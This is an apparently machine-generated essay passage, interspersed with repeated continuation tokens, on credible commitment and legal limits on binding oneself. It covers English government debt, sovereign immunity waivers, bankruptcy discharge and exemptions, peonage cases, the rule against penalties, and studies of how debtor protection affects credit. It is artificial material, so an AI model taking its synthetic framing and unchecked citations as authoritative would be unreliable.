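Cox replies that interest rates are a poor measure of trust. Charging an unreliable king more gives him a stronger reason to default, so lenders protect themselves mainly by lending less and for shorter periods. On that view, the amount of long-term debt is a better measure. It was zero until 1693, then reached £1.2 million in 1695 and £29.6 million in 1715.

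Cox also argues that Parliament's important contribution was its control over new borrowing. North and Weingast thought its consent protected lenders against default, but Cox points out that when the taxes set aside for a loan fell short, either the king or Parliament could cause a default by refusing to agree to new ones. The loans Parliament authorised rose from about 5% of the Crown's annual income under James II to about 75% in the first years of William and Mary. They were still 46% in 1699–1700, after the war with France had ended, so war alone does not explain the increase. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment*, cautions more generally that giving several bodies a veto over policy should make a government's promises more believable on average, but is neither necessary nor sufficient to do so.

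Another difficulty in using these figures to support Schelling is that the government also became much richer. Cox shows that tax receipts, which averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685, had more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700. Lenders would have been more willing to lend to a government with three times the income even if its promises were no more binding than before.

*The Stop of the Exchequer and the Secondary Market for English Sovereign Debt* (2019) avoids part of this problem by following the old debt that Charles II had stopped paying. When Parliament authorised payment to resume, buyers accepted a lower yield on this debt than they had when Charles was still paying some interest. They apparently trusted Parliament's promise more than they had trusted the king's, even after years without payment. Parliament's greater tax revenue may also have reassured them.

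Lenders to the English government in the 1690s seem to have relied on Parliament's control of taxes and on the government's need to borrow again, and probably not on the prospect of suing. In 1694 investors took up all of the Bank of England's first loan to the government within about two weeks, while the bankers whom Charles II had failed to pay were still in court. The English case therefore supports Schelling's wider argument, that a party gains by being able to bind itself, better than it supports his claim about lawsuits.

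### Governments that agree to be sued abroad

Foreigners who lend to a government may also be unable to sue, because its own courts may not help them and courts elsewhere long refused to hear such claims. Under the older rule of absolute immunity, a state could not be sued in another state's courts without its consent, and creditors could not seize its property. Since a state can be both wealthy and immune, its bonds are a good way to test whether being open to lawsuits, apart from having money, makes a promise believable.

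Weidemaier and Gulati, in *Differing Perceptions*, collected 1,906 government bonds issued since 1822, mostly in London and New York. Among those issued before 1975, only five series, all issued by Malaysia in 1965, waived the government's immunity from suit in the contract. If the power to be sued is valuable, one would expect more governments to have offered it to lenders in this way.

Then practice changed within a few years. The United States passed the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act in 1976, and Britain passed the State Immunity Act in 1978. Norway included a waiver in bonds it sold in New York in 1975, when the American bill was well advanced. In 1977 Finland promised to "irrevocably waive any immunity from jurisdiction" in New York and Finnish courts. Soon nearly every new bond in both markets included a waiver.

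Weidemaier and Gulati think lenders had seen little value in a waiver that a court might ignore. English judges had held that a state must consent at the time of the lawsuit, so it could sign a waiver, take the money and then withdraw its consent when sued. The US State Department took a similar position in 1961. A government's promise to let itself be sued was therefore no more enforceable than its promise to repay, which shows that a party cannot always give itself the power to be sued. The two statutes solved this problem by requiring courts to hold states to their waivers.

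They also suggest that governments had been afraid to be the first to use the clause. An unusual clause might have made investors suspect a default was likely, and officials would have had to defend it at home. Once the new laws had drawn attention to the subject, the few law firms that draft these bonds could assure each government that others were adopting the clause too.

Transnational Litigation Blog's *Contractual Waivers of Foreign Sovereign Immunity* reports that American courts treat a clause choosing which country's law governs a contract as an implied waiver of a foreign state's immunity. No other country's courts appear to do so.

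States had nevertheless sold bonds for more than 150 years without waivers. Many relied on their reputation for repaying. Riskier borrowers sometimes let lenders or the lenders' governments take over ports and other places where the borrowers collected revenue, so creditors could be paid without suing. Weidemaier and Gulati believe that creditworthy governments could have kept borrowing without waivers after the 1970s, and they do not measure whether the waivers lowered interest rates. Their study shows that lenders and governments valued the power to be sued once courts would uphold it, but not that borrowing depended on it.

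Even if a state agrees to be sued, its property may remain immune from seizure unless it waives that immunity separately. Panama was the first in the collection to do so, in 1977. Since then, 94% of bonds in the English market have included this second waiver. About 73% of bonds under New York law have included it since 1995. Creditors still struggle to collect. Holders of Argentine bonds with a broad waiver failed to seize diplomatic property because judges required the contract to mention such property expressly.

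A government can also keep most of its wealth at home, where foreign courts cannot reach it. But it then has to avoid buying goods or borrowing in places where creditors could seize the goods or the money. It may choose to pay a judgment that no court could enforce directly rather than stay out of those markets.

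## Legal limits on how far a person can bind themselves

From the late 1970s, a government could reassure lenders by waiving its immunity from suit. A person who borrows money in the United States or England does not have the same freedom to give up legal protections. Courts will hold people liable for their promises, but several rules limit what the other side can collect or demand, and people cannot waive most of these protections.

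| Rule | What a person cannot put behind a promise |
|---|---|
| Bankruptcy discharge | Most income earned after bankruptcy |
| Exempt property | Basic belongings and, in some places, a home |
| Limits on wage garnishment | More than a set part of each pay packet |
| End of imprisonment for debt | Liberty, if the person is unable to pay |
| Ban on peonage | Labour under threat of force or punishment |
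| No orders to perform personal services | The work itself, as opposed to money for failing to do it |
| Rule against penalties | A sum far above the other side's likely loss |

In the condition for a believable promise, the first three rules reduce W (the promiser's reachable assets), and the penalty rule limits D (the damages a court will award). The threat of jail or forced labour added to R (the promiser's other losses from a breach) until the law closed debtors' prisons and banned peonage.

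### Future income

Under Chapter 7, the main US bankruptcy procedure for people with little property, a trustee sells whatever the law lets creditors take and divides the money among them. The court then usually grants a discharge, which cancels most of the remaining debts. Suppose a baker owes $200,000 and the trustee raises $20,000. After the discharge, the baker no longer has to pay the other $180,000, even if a new job pays $150,000 a year. Higher earners may have to use Chapter 13 instead and pay creditors from their income for three to five years. In England, discharge normally comes after one year, though a court can make the bankrupt person hand over part of their income for up to three years.

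A lender might ask the baker to promise never to use this protection. The promise would be useless under the U.S. Code's *Effect of discharge*, because a discharge voids any judgment for a cancelled debt "whether or not discharge of such debt is waived". In one case, a creditor sued a debtor over a cancelled debt, and the debtor, who did not know the law, failed to mention his discharge. Klein, a bankruptcy judge, applied the rule anyway, so the debt stayed cancelled.

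Courts have refused to enforce several kinds of waiver. Caffey (1933), in *In re Weitzen*, rejected one, quoting a Massachusetts court's warning that if such waivers were enforceable, a simple clause in each contract would nullify the Bankruptcy Act for the vast majority of contract debts. In 2010 the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of New York rejected a waiver that debtors had given to settle a dispute, and noted that most courts treat waivers made before bankruptcy as void. *Statement Supporting Order Entering Judgment in Favor of Debtor/Defendant and Against Plaintiff* concerns a woman who needed a lawyer for family matters in December 2012 and was already considering bankruptcy. The lawyer made her agree not to discharge his fees. She filed for bankruptcy in April 2014, he sued to enforce the agreement, and the court refused.

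A debtor has more freedom to waive discharge after filing for bankruptcy. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, the debtor can waive the discharge of all debts in an agreement that the judge approves, or can "reaffirm" a particular debt, again with safeguards. Such a waiver can still bind the debtor in a later bankruptcy. In a 2005 case before the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, a doctor could not discharge a debt from his divorce in a second bankruptcy because he had agreed during an earlier one that it would survive.

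Bartell (2022) examined actual cases of these later waivers and concluded that they are never voluntary in any real sense, even though the debtor by then knows what the discharge is worth. Debtors typically give up the discharge to end or avoid a lawsuit that seeks to deny it to them. Many cannot afford to defend the case, and they fear criminal prosecution, usually without cause. Bartell argues that far fewer people would lose their discharge if judges seriously asked whether the waiver was in the debtor's interest.

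Some debts survive bankruptcy. The list in the U.S. Code's *Exceptions to discharge* includes certain taxes, child support, debts obtained by fraud and most student loans. A parent's duty to pay child support is therefore harder to escape in bankruptcy than a promise to repay a bank, but the parent can't add the bank loan to the list by agreement. The discharge also ends only the debtor's personal liability. As *The Discharge* explains, a lender with a claim on particular property can still take that property, and a guarantor still has to pay.

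The law does not allow a second Chapter 7 discharge in a case filed within eight years of the first. For a time, then, a new lender to someone who has just been through Chapter 7 faces less risk of losing its claim that way than it would with other borrowers.

### Basic belongings and part of each wage

The law also protects some property from creditors, both before and during bankruptcy. In England, a bankrupt person keeps the tools and vehicle they need for work, and the clothing, bedding and furniture they need for basic domestic life. American exemptions vary by state. Texas and Florida generally protect a family home whatever its value, within limits on the area of land, while other states protect only a fixed amount of its value.

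An unsecured lender (one with no claim on particular property) cannot rely on a waiver of these exemptions in a US bankruptcy. A homeowner can still mortgage the house, so for a home the rule restricts how the owner can pledge it more than how much they can pledge. The limits on household goods go further, because a federal rule from the 1980s stops consumer lenders from taking furniture and similar belongings as security while the borrower keeps using them, unless the loan paid for those goods.

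Wage garnishment is a court-backed procedure that makes an employer send part of a worker's pay to a creditor. For ordinary debts, US federal law limits the creditor to 25% of take-home pay or the amount by which weekly take-home pay exceeds 30 times the hourly minimum wage, whichever is less. With a minimum wage of $7.25, the second limit protects the first $217.50 of weekly take-home pay. A worker who takes home $200 a week loses nothing, one who takes home $240 can lose $22.50, and one who takes home $1,000 can lose $250. Some states protect more, and Texas forbids garnishment for most ordinary debts. Garnishment for child support can take more than half of a worker's take-home pay.

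These limits slow collection, which gives the debtor time to seek a discharge. A nurse who takes home $1,000 a week and owes $100,000 could lose $13,000 a year to a creditor, who would need almost eight years to collect even without interest. During that time, the nurse could file for bankruptcy and perhaps end the payments.

### Liberty

The threat of prison once gave debtors a reason to reveal hidden property, and gave their relatives a reason to pay. Congress ended imprisonment for debt in the federal courts in 1833, and most states restricted it in the following decades. In England, the Debtors Act 1869 ended it as a general remedy, but judges could still jail people for up to six weeks if they had the means to pay and refused. After the English reform, the threat of jail no longer backed the promises of people who were unable to pay, such as Schelling's contractor, but it still partly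 backed the promises of people who had the money.

English courts could imprison workers for up to three months for leaving a job before the contract ended. Steinfeld (2002) reports in *Freedom of Contract and Freedom of Person* that about 10,000 workers a year faced proceedings for breaking labour agreements between 1857 and 1875. Lawmakers believed that labour markets needed enforceable contracts and that suing workers who owned almost nothing was useless (the judgment-proof problem), so they used prison instead.

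Trade unions campaigned against these penalties, and Parliament repealed them in 1875. Employers did not face prison for breaking the same contracts, so the unions could argue that the law treated the two sides unequally. Over the next 25 years, Steinfeld writes, English lawyers increasingly saw criminal enforcement as turning a contract of service into a contract of slavery.

### Labour that a creditor can compel

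American courts began to disagree in the 1820s about whether a person could make a binding promise to work. Both sides were interpreting the ban on "involuntary servitude" in the 1787 law for the Northwest Territory. In 1821 Indiana's highest court freed Mary Clark, a Black woman who had bound herself to serve for 20 years, ruling that her service became involuntary once she wanted to leave. In 1828 the Illinois Supreme Court held that service remained voluntary if the worker had freely agreed to it at the start. The woman in that case had not freely agreed, since Illinois law let her master send her back to a slave state if she refused to sign a 40-year contract. The Thirteenth Amendment repeated the disputed words in 1865. Two years later Congress banned peonage, compulsory work to pay off a debt, even if the worker had agreed to it.

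The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911) concerned Alonzo Bailey, a Black farm worker who signed on for a year at $12 a month and received $15 in advance. His employer would keep $1.25 of his pay each month, so he would clear the debt in a year. He left after a little over a month without repaying the money. Alabama law treated leaving without good reason while still owing the advance as evidence that he had intended to defraud his employer from the start. The state's courts did not let him testify about his intentions. The jury convicted him, and he faced a $30 fine and costs, or 136 days of hard labour if he did not pay.

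The Court struck down the rule because its effect was to punish people for not working off a debt. It held that a labour contract exposes the worker to "liability for the loss due to the breach, but not to enforced labor". The company could still sue Bailey for its money, but it could not use the threat of a criminal conviction to keep him on the farm.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented with an argument close to Schelling's. He argued that employers who could do nothing about a broken promise would offer worse terms, so making labour contracts unenforceable would hurt workers as much as employers. He added that damages and fines both push people to keep their word, and he saw no reason for the state to allow one and forbid the other.

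Florida kept a similar law, and in 1943 a local court fined an illiterate Black labourer named Pollock $100 because he had taken a $5 advance and failed to do the work. He could not pay and went to jail. In *Pollock v. Williams*, Justice Jackson (1944) wrote for the Court that a state may punish real fraud but may not make failure to work off a debt any part of a crime, even if the worker agreed to the arrangement. He reasoned that workers protect themselves against low pay and bad treatment mainly by being able to change employers. If they cannot leave, they have "no power below to redress" harsh conditions and the employer has "no incentive above to relieve" them. Pope (2010), in *Contract, Race, and Freedom of Labor*, proposes using this passage as a general test of which rights the ban on involuntary servitude protects.

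Holmes and Jackson considered different parts of the bargain. A worker whom nobody can force to stay may find it harder to get an advance, as Holmes feared, but he can object to bad food or unpaid hours and be taken seriously. Jackson drew on a 1910 federal report about Maine lumber camps, which described agents telling recruits that the camps were a few miles from a town. Some recruits then had to walk 60 or 70 miles into the forest, and those who refused to work faced arrest over their travel advances. A stronger power to bind themselves would have done little for these workers, because they had agreed to the work on the basis of a lie.

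Steinfeld accepts Holmes's logical point that any remedy gives the worker a choice between working and something unpleasant. Damages and prison therefore differ only in degree, and the law has to decide which choices are too harsh to impose. For someone like Bailey, the difference was very large, because a civil judgment could have taken at most the little he owned or later earned.

### The work itself

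Even without threatening jail, a court could in theory order someone to do the job they had promised. Judges make such orders for the sale of a house, but they refuse to make them for personal services. An English court came close in *Lumley v. Wagner* (1852), when it barred an opera singer from performing elsewhere during her contract, but it did not order her to sing.

In November 1851 the singer Johanna Wagner agreed to appear at Her Majesty's Theatre in London, run by Benjamin Lumley. According to E-Law Resources' *Lumley v Wagner*, the engagement was for three months, and she promised not to sing anywhere else during that time. Frederick Gye of the rival Covent Garden theatre then offered her more money. In April 1852 The Spectator reported that Lumley had asked a court to stop her from singing there. Wagner's lawyers argued that an injunction would indirectly force her to perform for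 Lumley, but the court granted it. The Lord Chancellor accepted that he could not make her sing, but held that he could make her keep her promise not to sing for anyone else.

The injunction could stop Wagner from singing for Gye, but it didn't make her sing for Lumley. Lumley also claimed £20,000 in damages. By July, The Spectator reported, he was leaving for Paris and the lease of his theatre was on the market.

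Later English courts considered what choices an injunction would leave the singer or actor. In 1936 a court stopped Bette Davis from making films for Warner Brothers' rivals, reasoning that she could earn a living another way. In 1967 another refused to stop the Troggs, a pop group, from hiring a new manager, because they could not work without a manager and would have had to keep one they no longer trusted. The 1992 Act that governs British collective agreements now forbids courts to compel an employee to work, whether by a direct order or by an injunction. California also limits how long a contract can bind an employee, and in 1944 Olivia de Havilland relied on that limit to leave Warner Brothers after seven years.

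A star singer can therefore make a binding promise to pay damages for failing to perform, and sometimes not to work for competitors for a period. But an employer who has planned a season around that singer cannot legally force them to perform.

### A sum above the loss

The rules described so far protect people from losing their livelihood or freedom. The penalty rule also applies between large companies with lawyers on both sides, which makes it the hardest of these limits to justify.

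Parties to a contract may agree in advance how much one will pay if it breaks its promise. Under the traditional rule, courts enforce the sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the likely loss. If the sum is far higher, they treat it as a penalty, and the victim of the breach can recover only its actual loss.

In *Lake River Corp. v. Carborundum Co.*, Judge Posner (1985) applied this rule to a contract for bagging an abrasive powder used in making steel. Lake River bought an $89,000 bagging system at Carborundum's insistence. In return, Carborundum promised to send at least 22,500 tons over three years, for about $533,000, and to pay for any shortfall as if Lake River had bagged it. Demand for steel collapsed and Carborundum sent only 12,000 tons, so it owed $241,000 under that promise.

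Lake River had expected a profit of $107,000. Because it would save most of its costs on powder that never arrived, the clause would have given it more than that whenever the breach occurred:

| Share of the work done before the breach | Lake River's profit with the clause |
|---|---|
| None | $444,000 |
| 55% | $260,000 |
| 90% | $141,000 |
| All (no breach) | $107,000 |

Posner held that the clause was a penalty under Illinois law, but doubted that the rule against penalties made sense for companies like these. By agreeing to pay in full whatever happened, Carborundum had made its guarantee more believable. A supplier may refuse to buy special equipment without such a clause, so enforcing penalties can make some good contracts possible.

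The clause can also help customers tell reliable firms from unreliable ones. Suppose two builders look alike, but one finishes late on 1% of jobs and the other on 20%. Ordinary damages rarely cover all the trouble a delay causes, so a customer would pay $3,000 more for the punctual builder. An offer to pay an extra $50,000 for finishing late would cost the punctual builder $500 on average and the other $10,000, so only the punctual one would make it in return for $3,000. If courts won't enforce the $50,000 payment, both builders can promise it at no risk, and the customer learns nothing. The signal can also fail if the unreliable builder has little money. With only $5,000 to lose, that builder would risk $1,000 on average and could copy the offer.

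Charles Goetz and Robert Scott had attacked the rule in 1977, in *Liquidated Damages, Penalties and the Just Compensation Principle*, which Posner cited. They imagined a sports fan who hires a bus to an important game and would be miserable if he missed it. A court would award little for that misery. The bus company controls how well the bus is maintained, so it may be the best party to insure the fan against a breakdown. It can sell him that insurance by agreeing in advance to pay more than his provable loss.

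A common defence of the rule is that a penalty can stop a breach that would leave everyone better off, as with the joiner who would have had to build a shop's counter at a large loss. In Posner's example, breaking a contract would gain one side $20,000 and cost the other $12,000, but a $25,000 penalty makes the breach unprofitable. This defence is weaker than it looks, because the side that was promised something can agree to release the other. Any payment between $12,000 and $20,000 for a release would leave both better off. The penalty does lasting harm only if the two sides cannot agree on a figure or if negotiating costs too much.

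Posner also considered the effect on other creditors, who lose money if a company goes bankrupt, which is more likely when it owes large penalties. He thought this a minor argument, since the law does little to stop businesses from taking risks. A penalty can also give the party who would collect it a reason to be an unhelpful partner. In the figures above, Lake River stood to make more from a breach than from the completed work.

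Careful drafting can avoid much of the rule. If Carborundum had agreed to a flat fee of $533,000 for up to 22,500 tons of bagging, it would have owed the full fee however little it sent, and the fee probably wouldn't have counted as a penalty because there would have been no breach. English law has also become more permissive. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court held that a sum is a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in performance. It upheld an £85 charge on a driver who had overstayed in a free car park, although the operator had lost nothing.

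### Why the law refuses promises from willing people

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the best-known argument against enforcing a contract to sell oneself into slavery. We normally respect people's choices for the sake of their freedom. Someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all his later freedom with one choice, so respect for freedom cannot be a reason to enforce the sale.

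The argument is strong against slavery, but it applies less clearly to Alonzo Bailey, who had promised only a year of work and would then have been free again, as a soldier is. Mill also suggested that people should have some freedom to withdraw from almost any engagement except, perhaps, one concerning money. This fits the Court's later distinction between forcing someone to work and making them pay damages, but it does not support the bankruptcy discharge, which releases people from money debts.

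Anthony Kronman's *Paternalism and the Law of Contracts* (1983) gives a reason that covers shorter promises. People's goals change, and someone forced to keep serving a goal they have come to reject may lose their self-respect. A worker who can pay damages and leave can avoid this. Kronman justifies rules such as cooling-off periods differently, as protection against hasty decisions.

A worker can use Kronman's way out only if they can afford it. An employer who could charge $100,000 for quitting would keep most workers from leaving as effectively as an Alabama sheriff did. The penalty rule stops the employer from collecting a sum so far above its loss, and bankruptcy discharge lets an indebted worker start again. These two rules therefore prevent some of the same coercion as the ban on peonage, although Kronman's argument from self-respect does not justify applying the penalty rule to Carborundum.

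The legal scholar Thomas Jackson (not the judge in Pollock's case) defended the discharge in *The Fresh-Start Policy in Bankruptcy Law* (1985). He argued that people tend to spend impulsively and underestimate the chance that things will go wrong. If they could waive the discharge, many would, for the same reasons they borrow too much. Lenders are also often better at judging the risk, and a lender that may lose its money has a reason to be careful.

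This explains why the law ignores a waiver signed with the loan but may accept one made after filing, when the borrower has seen what went wrong. It is a weaker justification for restricting a cautious borrower who understands the risk and wants a cheaper loan, because that borrower pays for a protection designed for others. A legislature could let such borrowers waive the discharge after taking advice, but lenders might then require every borrower to go through the procedure, which was the worry quoted in Caffey.

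The law also limits such promises because they can harm people who did not sign them. If a father pledges all his future wages, his children bear part of the cost, and so may taxpayers who have to support the family. This is a good argument for exempting basic property and part of a worker's wages. Justice Jackson argued similarly that workers who cannot leave their jobs worsen conditions for everyone who competes with them. A worker might gain by offering to be bound more tightly than the others, just as a buyer gains from being the only one who can promise to pay later. But if all the workers make the same offer, they all lose the right to leave without gaining any advantage over each other.

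Susan Rose-Ackerman's *Inalienability and the Theory of Property Rights* (1985) treats such side effects as one of several reasons for forbidding a sale. Other reasons are to direct a benefit to a particular group and to protect duties and rights that a democracy needs its citizens to keep. The right to vote is a clear example. A voter who sold a vote might be content with the price, but the buyer would gain power over everybody else.

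### When being unable to promise is a protection

Schelling gives another reason for such limits in a footnote to his essay on bargaining. Being unable to make an enforceable promise can protect a person from extortion, just as being unable to do what the threatener wants can. This reason applies even if the promiser is not foolish and the promise would not harm outsiders. His example is the compulsory secret ballot, which is a nuisance to a voter who would like to sell a vote. It also protects voters from threats, since a landlord who cannot learn how a tenant voted gains nothing by threatening eviction.

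Schelling lists similar devices that take away a power someone might otherwise be bullied into using. Some trucks carry signs saying that the driver cannot control the alarm and locks, banks put time locks on their vaults, and many universities do not let teachers change a grade once they have recorded it.

Ballot secrecy has to be compulsory because, if voters could choose to show their ballots, the landlord could demand to see them, and a refusal would itself look suspicious. Schelling does not apply this to debt, but the same reasoning supports making the discharge impossible to waive. The woman who promised not to discharge her lawyer's fees needed his help, and he asked for the promise as a condition. If courts enforced such promises, anyone who had something she urgently needed could have asked for the same.

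This protection works best before anyone makes a threat, because it leaves the threatener with nothing to gain. It does not help Schelling's captive, whom the kidnapper already holds and would release in exchange for a believable promise of silence. It also does not help a loan applicant whom the lender is free to turn away.

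## What debtor protection does to credit and wages

A lender who expects to collect less from a borrower can charge more, lend less or refuse the loan, so debtor protection hurts people long before they are in trouble. But it also makes borrowing safer, so people may want to borrow more. Economists have tried to measure which effect is larger, mostly in the United States, where states set their own exemptions and bankruptcy is common. More than 500,000 Americans filed for bankruptcy in 2025, nearly 50% more than in 2022, according to Salon's *Personal bankruptcy filings are soaring in 2026, signaling growing economic distress* (2026).

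### How an exemption changes a loan

Gropp, Scholz and White (1996), in *Personal Bankruptcy and Credit Supply and Demand*, start from a borrower who does not know how much wealth they will have when a debt falls due. If it turns out to be below the exemption, they can file for bankruptcy and repay nothing. If it is a little above, they hand over only the excess. They repay in full once their wealth exceeds the exemption plus the debt. For someone who owes $20,000 including interest, the repayments look like this:

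| Borrower's wealth when the debt falls due | Repayment with a $30,000 exemption | Repayment with a $50,000 exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $40,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| $60,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| $80,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The higher exemption costs the lender $10,000 in each of the two middle rows. Suppose the lender raises the interest rate just enough to make up for this. The borrower then pays more if they end up with $80,000 and keeps $10,000 more if they end up with $40,000. This works like insurance, with the premium built into the interest rate. Anyone who worries more about being poor than about being slightly less rich will find the loan more attractive, even at the higher rate.

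Lenders may still cut back because borrowers differ. Some file for bankruptcy whenever they would gain financially, while others file only after an illness or the loss of a job. A higher exemption increases lenders' losses more on the first group, but lenders often cannot tell the two groups apart. They may respond by checking credit histories more closely and turning more people away, including some who would have repaid.

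### States with generous exemptions

Gropp and colleagues tested this with a 1983 survey of 3,706 households. For most of their comparison, Iowa counted as protecting $500 of home equity, while Texas protected all of it. The survey asked whether a household had been refused credit in the past three years, or had not applied because it expected a refusal. About 17% answered yes. After adjusting for income, assets, age and other characteristics, a yes was 5.5 percentage points more likely in states with unlimited exemptions than in those with the lowest. Among the poorest quarter of households by assets, the difference was 10.2 points.

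In states with higher exemptions, households in the top half by assets held more debt and those in the bottom quarter held less. Poorer households in these states also paid higher rates on car loans. On these figures, generous exemptions moved credit towards wealthier people, although lawmakers presumably meant them to help people with little money.

Hynes (2006), in *Credit Markets, Exemptions, and Households with Nothing to Exempt*, points out that the result for poor households is odd. In the table above, the borrower with $25,000 repays nothing under either exemption, so raising the exemption should make no difference to a lender who expects that outcome. The poorest quarter of households in the survey had less than about $7,900 in assets. At most three states in the sample had exemptions below that, so nearly all of these households could already protect everything they owned. An unlimited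 exemption gave them no extra protection unless they became much richer between borrowing and repaying.

One possible explanation is that states with generous exemptions also make debts harder to collect in other ways. In 1983 only some states let borrowers waive their exemptions or assign future wages to a lender. States also differed in garnishment limits and in how local courts and lawyers handled debts. Hynes added measures of these laws and rough indicators of states' political leanings to the analysis, but the original results hardly changed, so the puzzle remained.

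Research published by the Cato Institute found a similar pattern among business owners. Homeowners in states with unlimited homestead exemptions were 35% more likely to own a business than homeowners in states with low exemptions. Renters were 29% more likely, although most have no home equity for the exemption to protect. Lenders' behaviour also casts doubt on the effect of exemptions. Hynes notes that during the long campaign for stricter bankruptcy law, lenders showed almost no interest in lowering exemptions, and even opposed a cap on homestead exemptions for fear of losing support for the rest of the bill. The 1983 survey therefore shows that poor households had more trouble borrowing in some states, but it is weak evidence that exemptions were the cause.

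### Small firms

NBER's *Generous Bankruptcy Rules Limit Small Firm Credit* explains that a loan to an unincorporated business is legally a loan to its owner. If the business fails, the owner can file for personal bankruptcy and keep whatever assets the state exempts. Berkowitz and White (2004), in *Bankruptcy and small firms' access to credit*, found that small firms in states with unlimited homestead exemptions were more likely to be refused credit than those in states with low exemptions. The loans they did get were smaller and carried higher interest rates.

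This is another comparison between states, so it could have the problem that Hynes raises. *It's not (only) personal, it's business* (Cole, Damm and colleagues, 2025) has a better design. It uses 70 increases in homestead exemptions between 2006 and 2018 to compare areas on either side of state borders, where local economies are alike but the law differs. After an increase, new bank lending to businesses fell by 1% to 2%. The paper estimates the total reduction at roughly $4.2 billion to $7.1 billion over the period.

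The fall was largest for the smallest firms, and the number of businesses and jobs declined only among these firms. In data on individual households, Cole and colleagues also found that both business and personal debt fell for borrowers whose home equity the new exemption covered. The people who lost credit were therefore those from whom creditors could now seize less, as the theory predicts, a pattern the 1983 survey did not show.

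### The reform of 2005

In 2005 Congress made bankruptcy harder to use. The new law restricted Chapter 7 for people with above-average incomes, required money-management courses and lengthened the wait before a second filing. The average cost of a Chapter 7 case rose from $868 to $1,309. Judge Posner predicted that the law would lower interest rates and so benefit borrowers. Critics replied that lenders would keep the savings, and that the law would hurt people who had lost a job or fallen ill.

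*The Economic Consequences of Bankruptcy Reform* (Gross, Kluender and colleagues, 2020) tested both predictions. People rushed to file before the deadline, and courts received about 428,000 cases in the last week, compared with the usual 30,000 or so. Afterwards the filing rate fell by roughly half. After accounting for the rush, about a million fewer people filed by the end of 2007 than if past trends had continued.

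The law applied in every state, so the researchers compared people with different credit scores. People with high scores almost never filed for bankruptcy, so the law could hardly change the risk of lending to them. Among subprime borrowers, who have low scores, the chance of filing within a year fell by about 1.75 percentage points. The researchers then examined about 380,000 credit card offers that lenders mailed to households between 2004 and 2007.

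Each one-percentage-point fall in the risk of bankruptcy reduced the interest rate lenders offered by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points. For subprime borrowers, the total reduction was 1.26 to 1.58 points. The gap between their rates and other borrowers' began to narrow when Congress passed the law in April 2005, six months before it took effect. This timing makes sense because lenders set rates according to what they expect to collect later.

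To judge whether lenders passed on most of their savings, one needs to know how far rates would have fallen under perfect competition, where lenders make no excess profit. In Gross and colleagues' model, the fall for each one-point drop in filing risk is

(1 + r) ÷ (1 − p) × s

where r is the interest rate, p is the share of borrowers who file for bankruptcy, and s is the share of the debt that people repay if the law puts them off filing. For subprime borrowers before the reform, r was 13.4% and p was 3.1%. About 68% kept up with payments on a new card, which gives a rough figure for s. Suppose a lender has 100 such borrowers who each owe $100 before interest. If one fewer goes bankrupt, that person owes $113.40 and repays about $78 of it. Spread over the 97 or so borrowers who do not file, this lets the lender charge each about 80 cents less, or 0.8 percentage points. Across different groups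 and measures of default, the benchmark was between 0.8 and 1.13 points. The actual fall of 0.7 to 0.9 suggests that borrowers received much of the benefit.

The critics were also right. The researchers linked Californian hospital records to credit reports and followed uninsured people aged 25 to 64 who went into hospital. Before the reform, the hospital stay raised their chance of filing for bankruptcy within two years by 1.49 percentage points. After the reform, it raised the chance by only 0.43 points, about 70% less. Yet in both periods, the stay added nearly $7,000 to the debts that creditors had sent to collection agencies.

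Congress wanted to stop well-paid people from abusing bankruptcy, but the average income of those who filed did not fall. The law mostly made filing more expensive and more trouble for everyone.

The gains and losses therefore went to different people. A subprime borrower with a $3,000 balance would save about $38 to $47 a year if the lower rates applied to all of it. Someone who owes $7,000 after a hospital stay and can no longer afford to file for bankruptcy could lose far more, but few borrowers are in this position. Stronger liability most clearly benefits people who would have repaid anyway and who previously paid extra because lenders could not tell them apart from other borrowers.

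### When protection makes people borrow more

*Personal Bankruptcy Protection and Household Debt* (Severino, Brown and Chakrabarti, 2024) gives a reason not to assume that higher interest rates mean protection harms borrowers. It examines 37 changes to exemptions in 26 states between 1999 and 2005, using a 1% sample of Americans with credit records. Part of the analysis compares only neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border.

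The average change raised the exemption by about half. Credit card interest rates rose by roughly 0.45 percentage points, from an average of 12.7%. Card debt did not change across the whole population, but it rose among homeowners in poorer areas, by an average of $156 in the full sample and $534 in the border counties. If lenders' caution had been the only effect, people would have borrowed less.

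When the price and quantity of something both rise, demand must have grown by more than supply shrank. These homeowners apparently wanted the extra protection enough to borrow more at a higher rate. The higher rate cost them only about $31 extra a year on their average card balance of about $6,850, and the average change protected up to $39,000 more of their property.

Something else, such as a local boom, could have led people to borrow more just as politicians happened to raise exemptions. A boom should also have increased mortgages and car loans, whereas higher exemptions should have little effect on them because those lenders can still take the house or car. Severino and colleagues found no rise in either among the homeowners whose card debt increased. These homeowners also didn't fall behind on their cards more often, which one would expect if they had started to borrow recklessly, though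 late payments on their car loans rose slightly.

This differs from the 1983 survey, in which poorer households borrowed less where exemptions were high, but the two studies looked at different kinds of poor household. The poorest households in the 1983 survey owned almost nothing, so an exemption had little to protect, while those in the later study had a mortgage and therefore usually some home equity. The extra borrowing in the later study also came from people who already had credit cards, so it does not show that protection helped anyone get a first card.

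After 2005, the effect of larger exemptions on demand for credit no longer outweighed their effect on supply. Severino and colleagues suggest that once bankruptcy became more expensive, a larger exemption was worth less to borrowers. This fits the decline in small-business lending that Cole and colleagues found from 2006 onwards. *Personal Bankruptcy Reform and Credit Markets*, a 2026 comparison of several countries, also points to reduced supply. In countries that made their laws more lenient, filings rose for three or four years and then returned to normal, but household credit kept growing more slowly because lenders had become stricter.

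### Marriages in the American South

All these borrowers could already discharge their debts in bankruptcy, so the studies measure the effect of slightly more or less protection. *Bankruptcy and Investment* (Koudijs and Salisbury, 2016) examines the American South in the 1840s, where borrowers had almost no protection. There was no lasting way to cancel a debt through bankruptcy, and creditors could have borrowers jailed to force them to give up their remaining property. A husband's creditors could also take most of what his wife had brought to the marriage.

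After a financial crisis in 1837 ruined many families, several southern states passed laws that stopped a husband's creditors from seizing his wife's property. The laws protected part of the family's wealth if the husband's business failed, but the wife still could not control her property or borrow in her own name.

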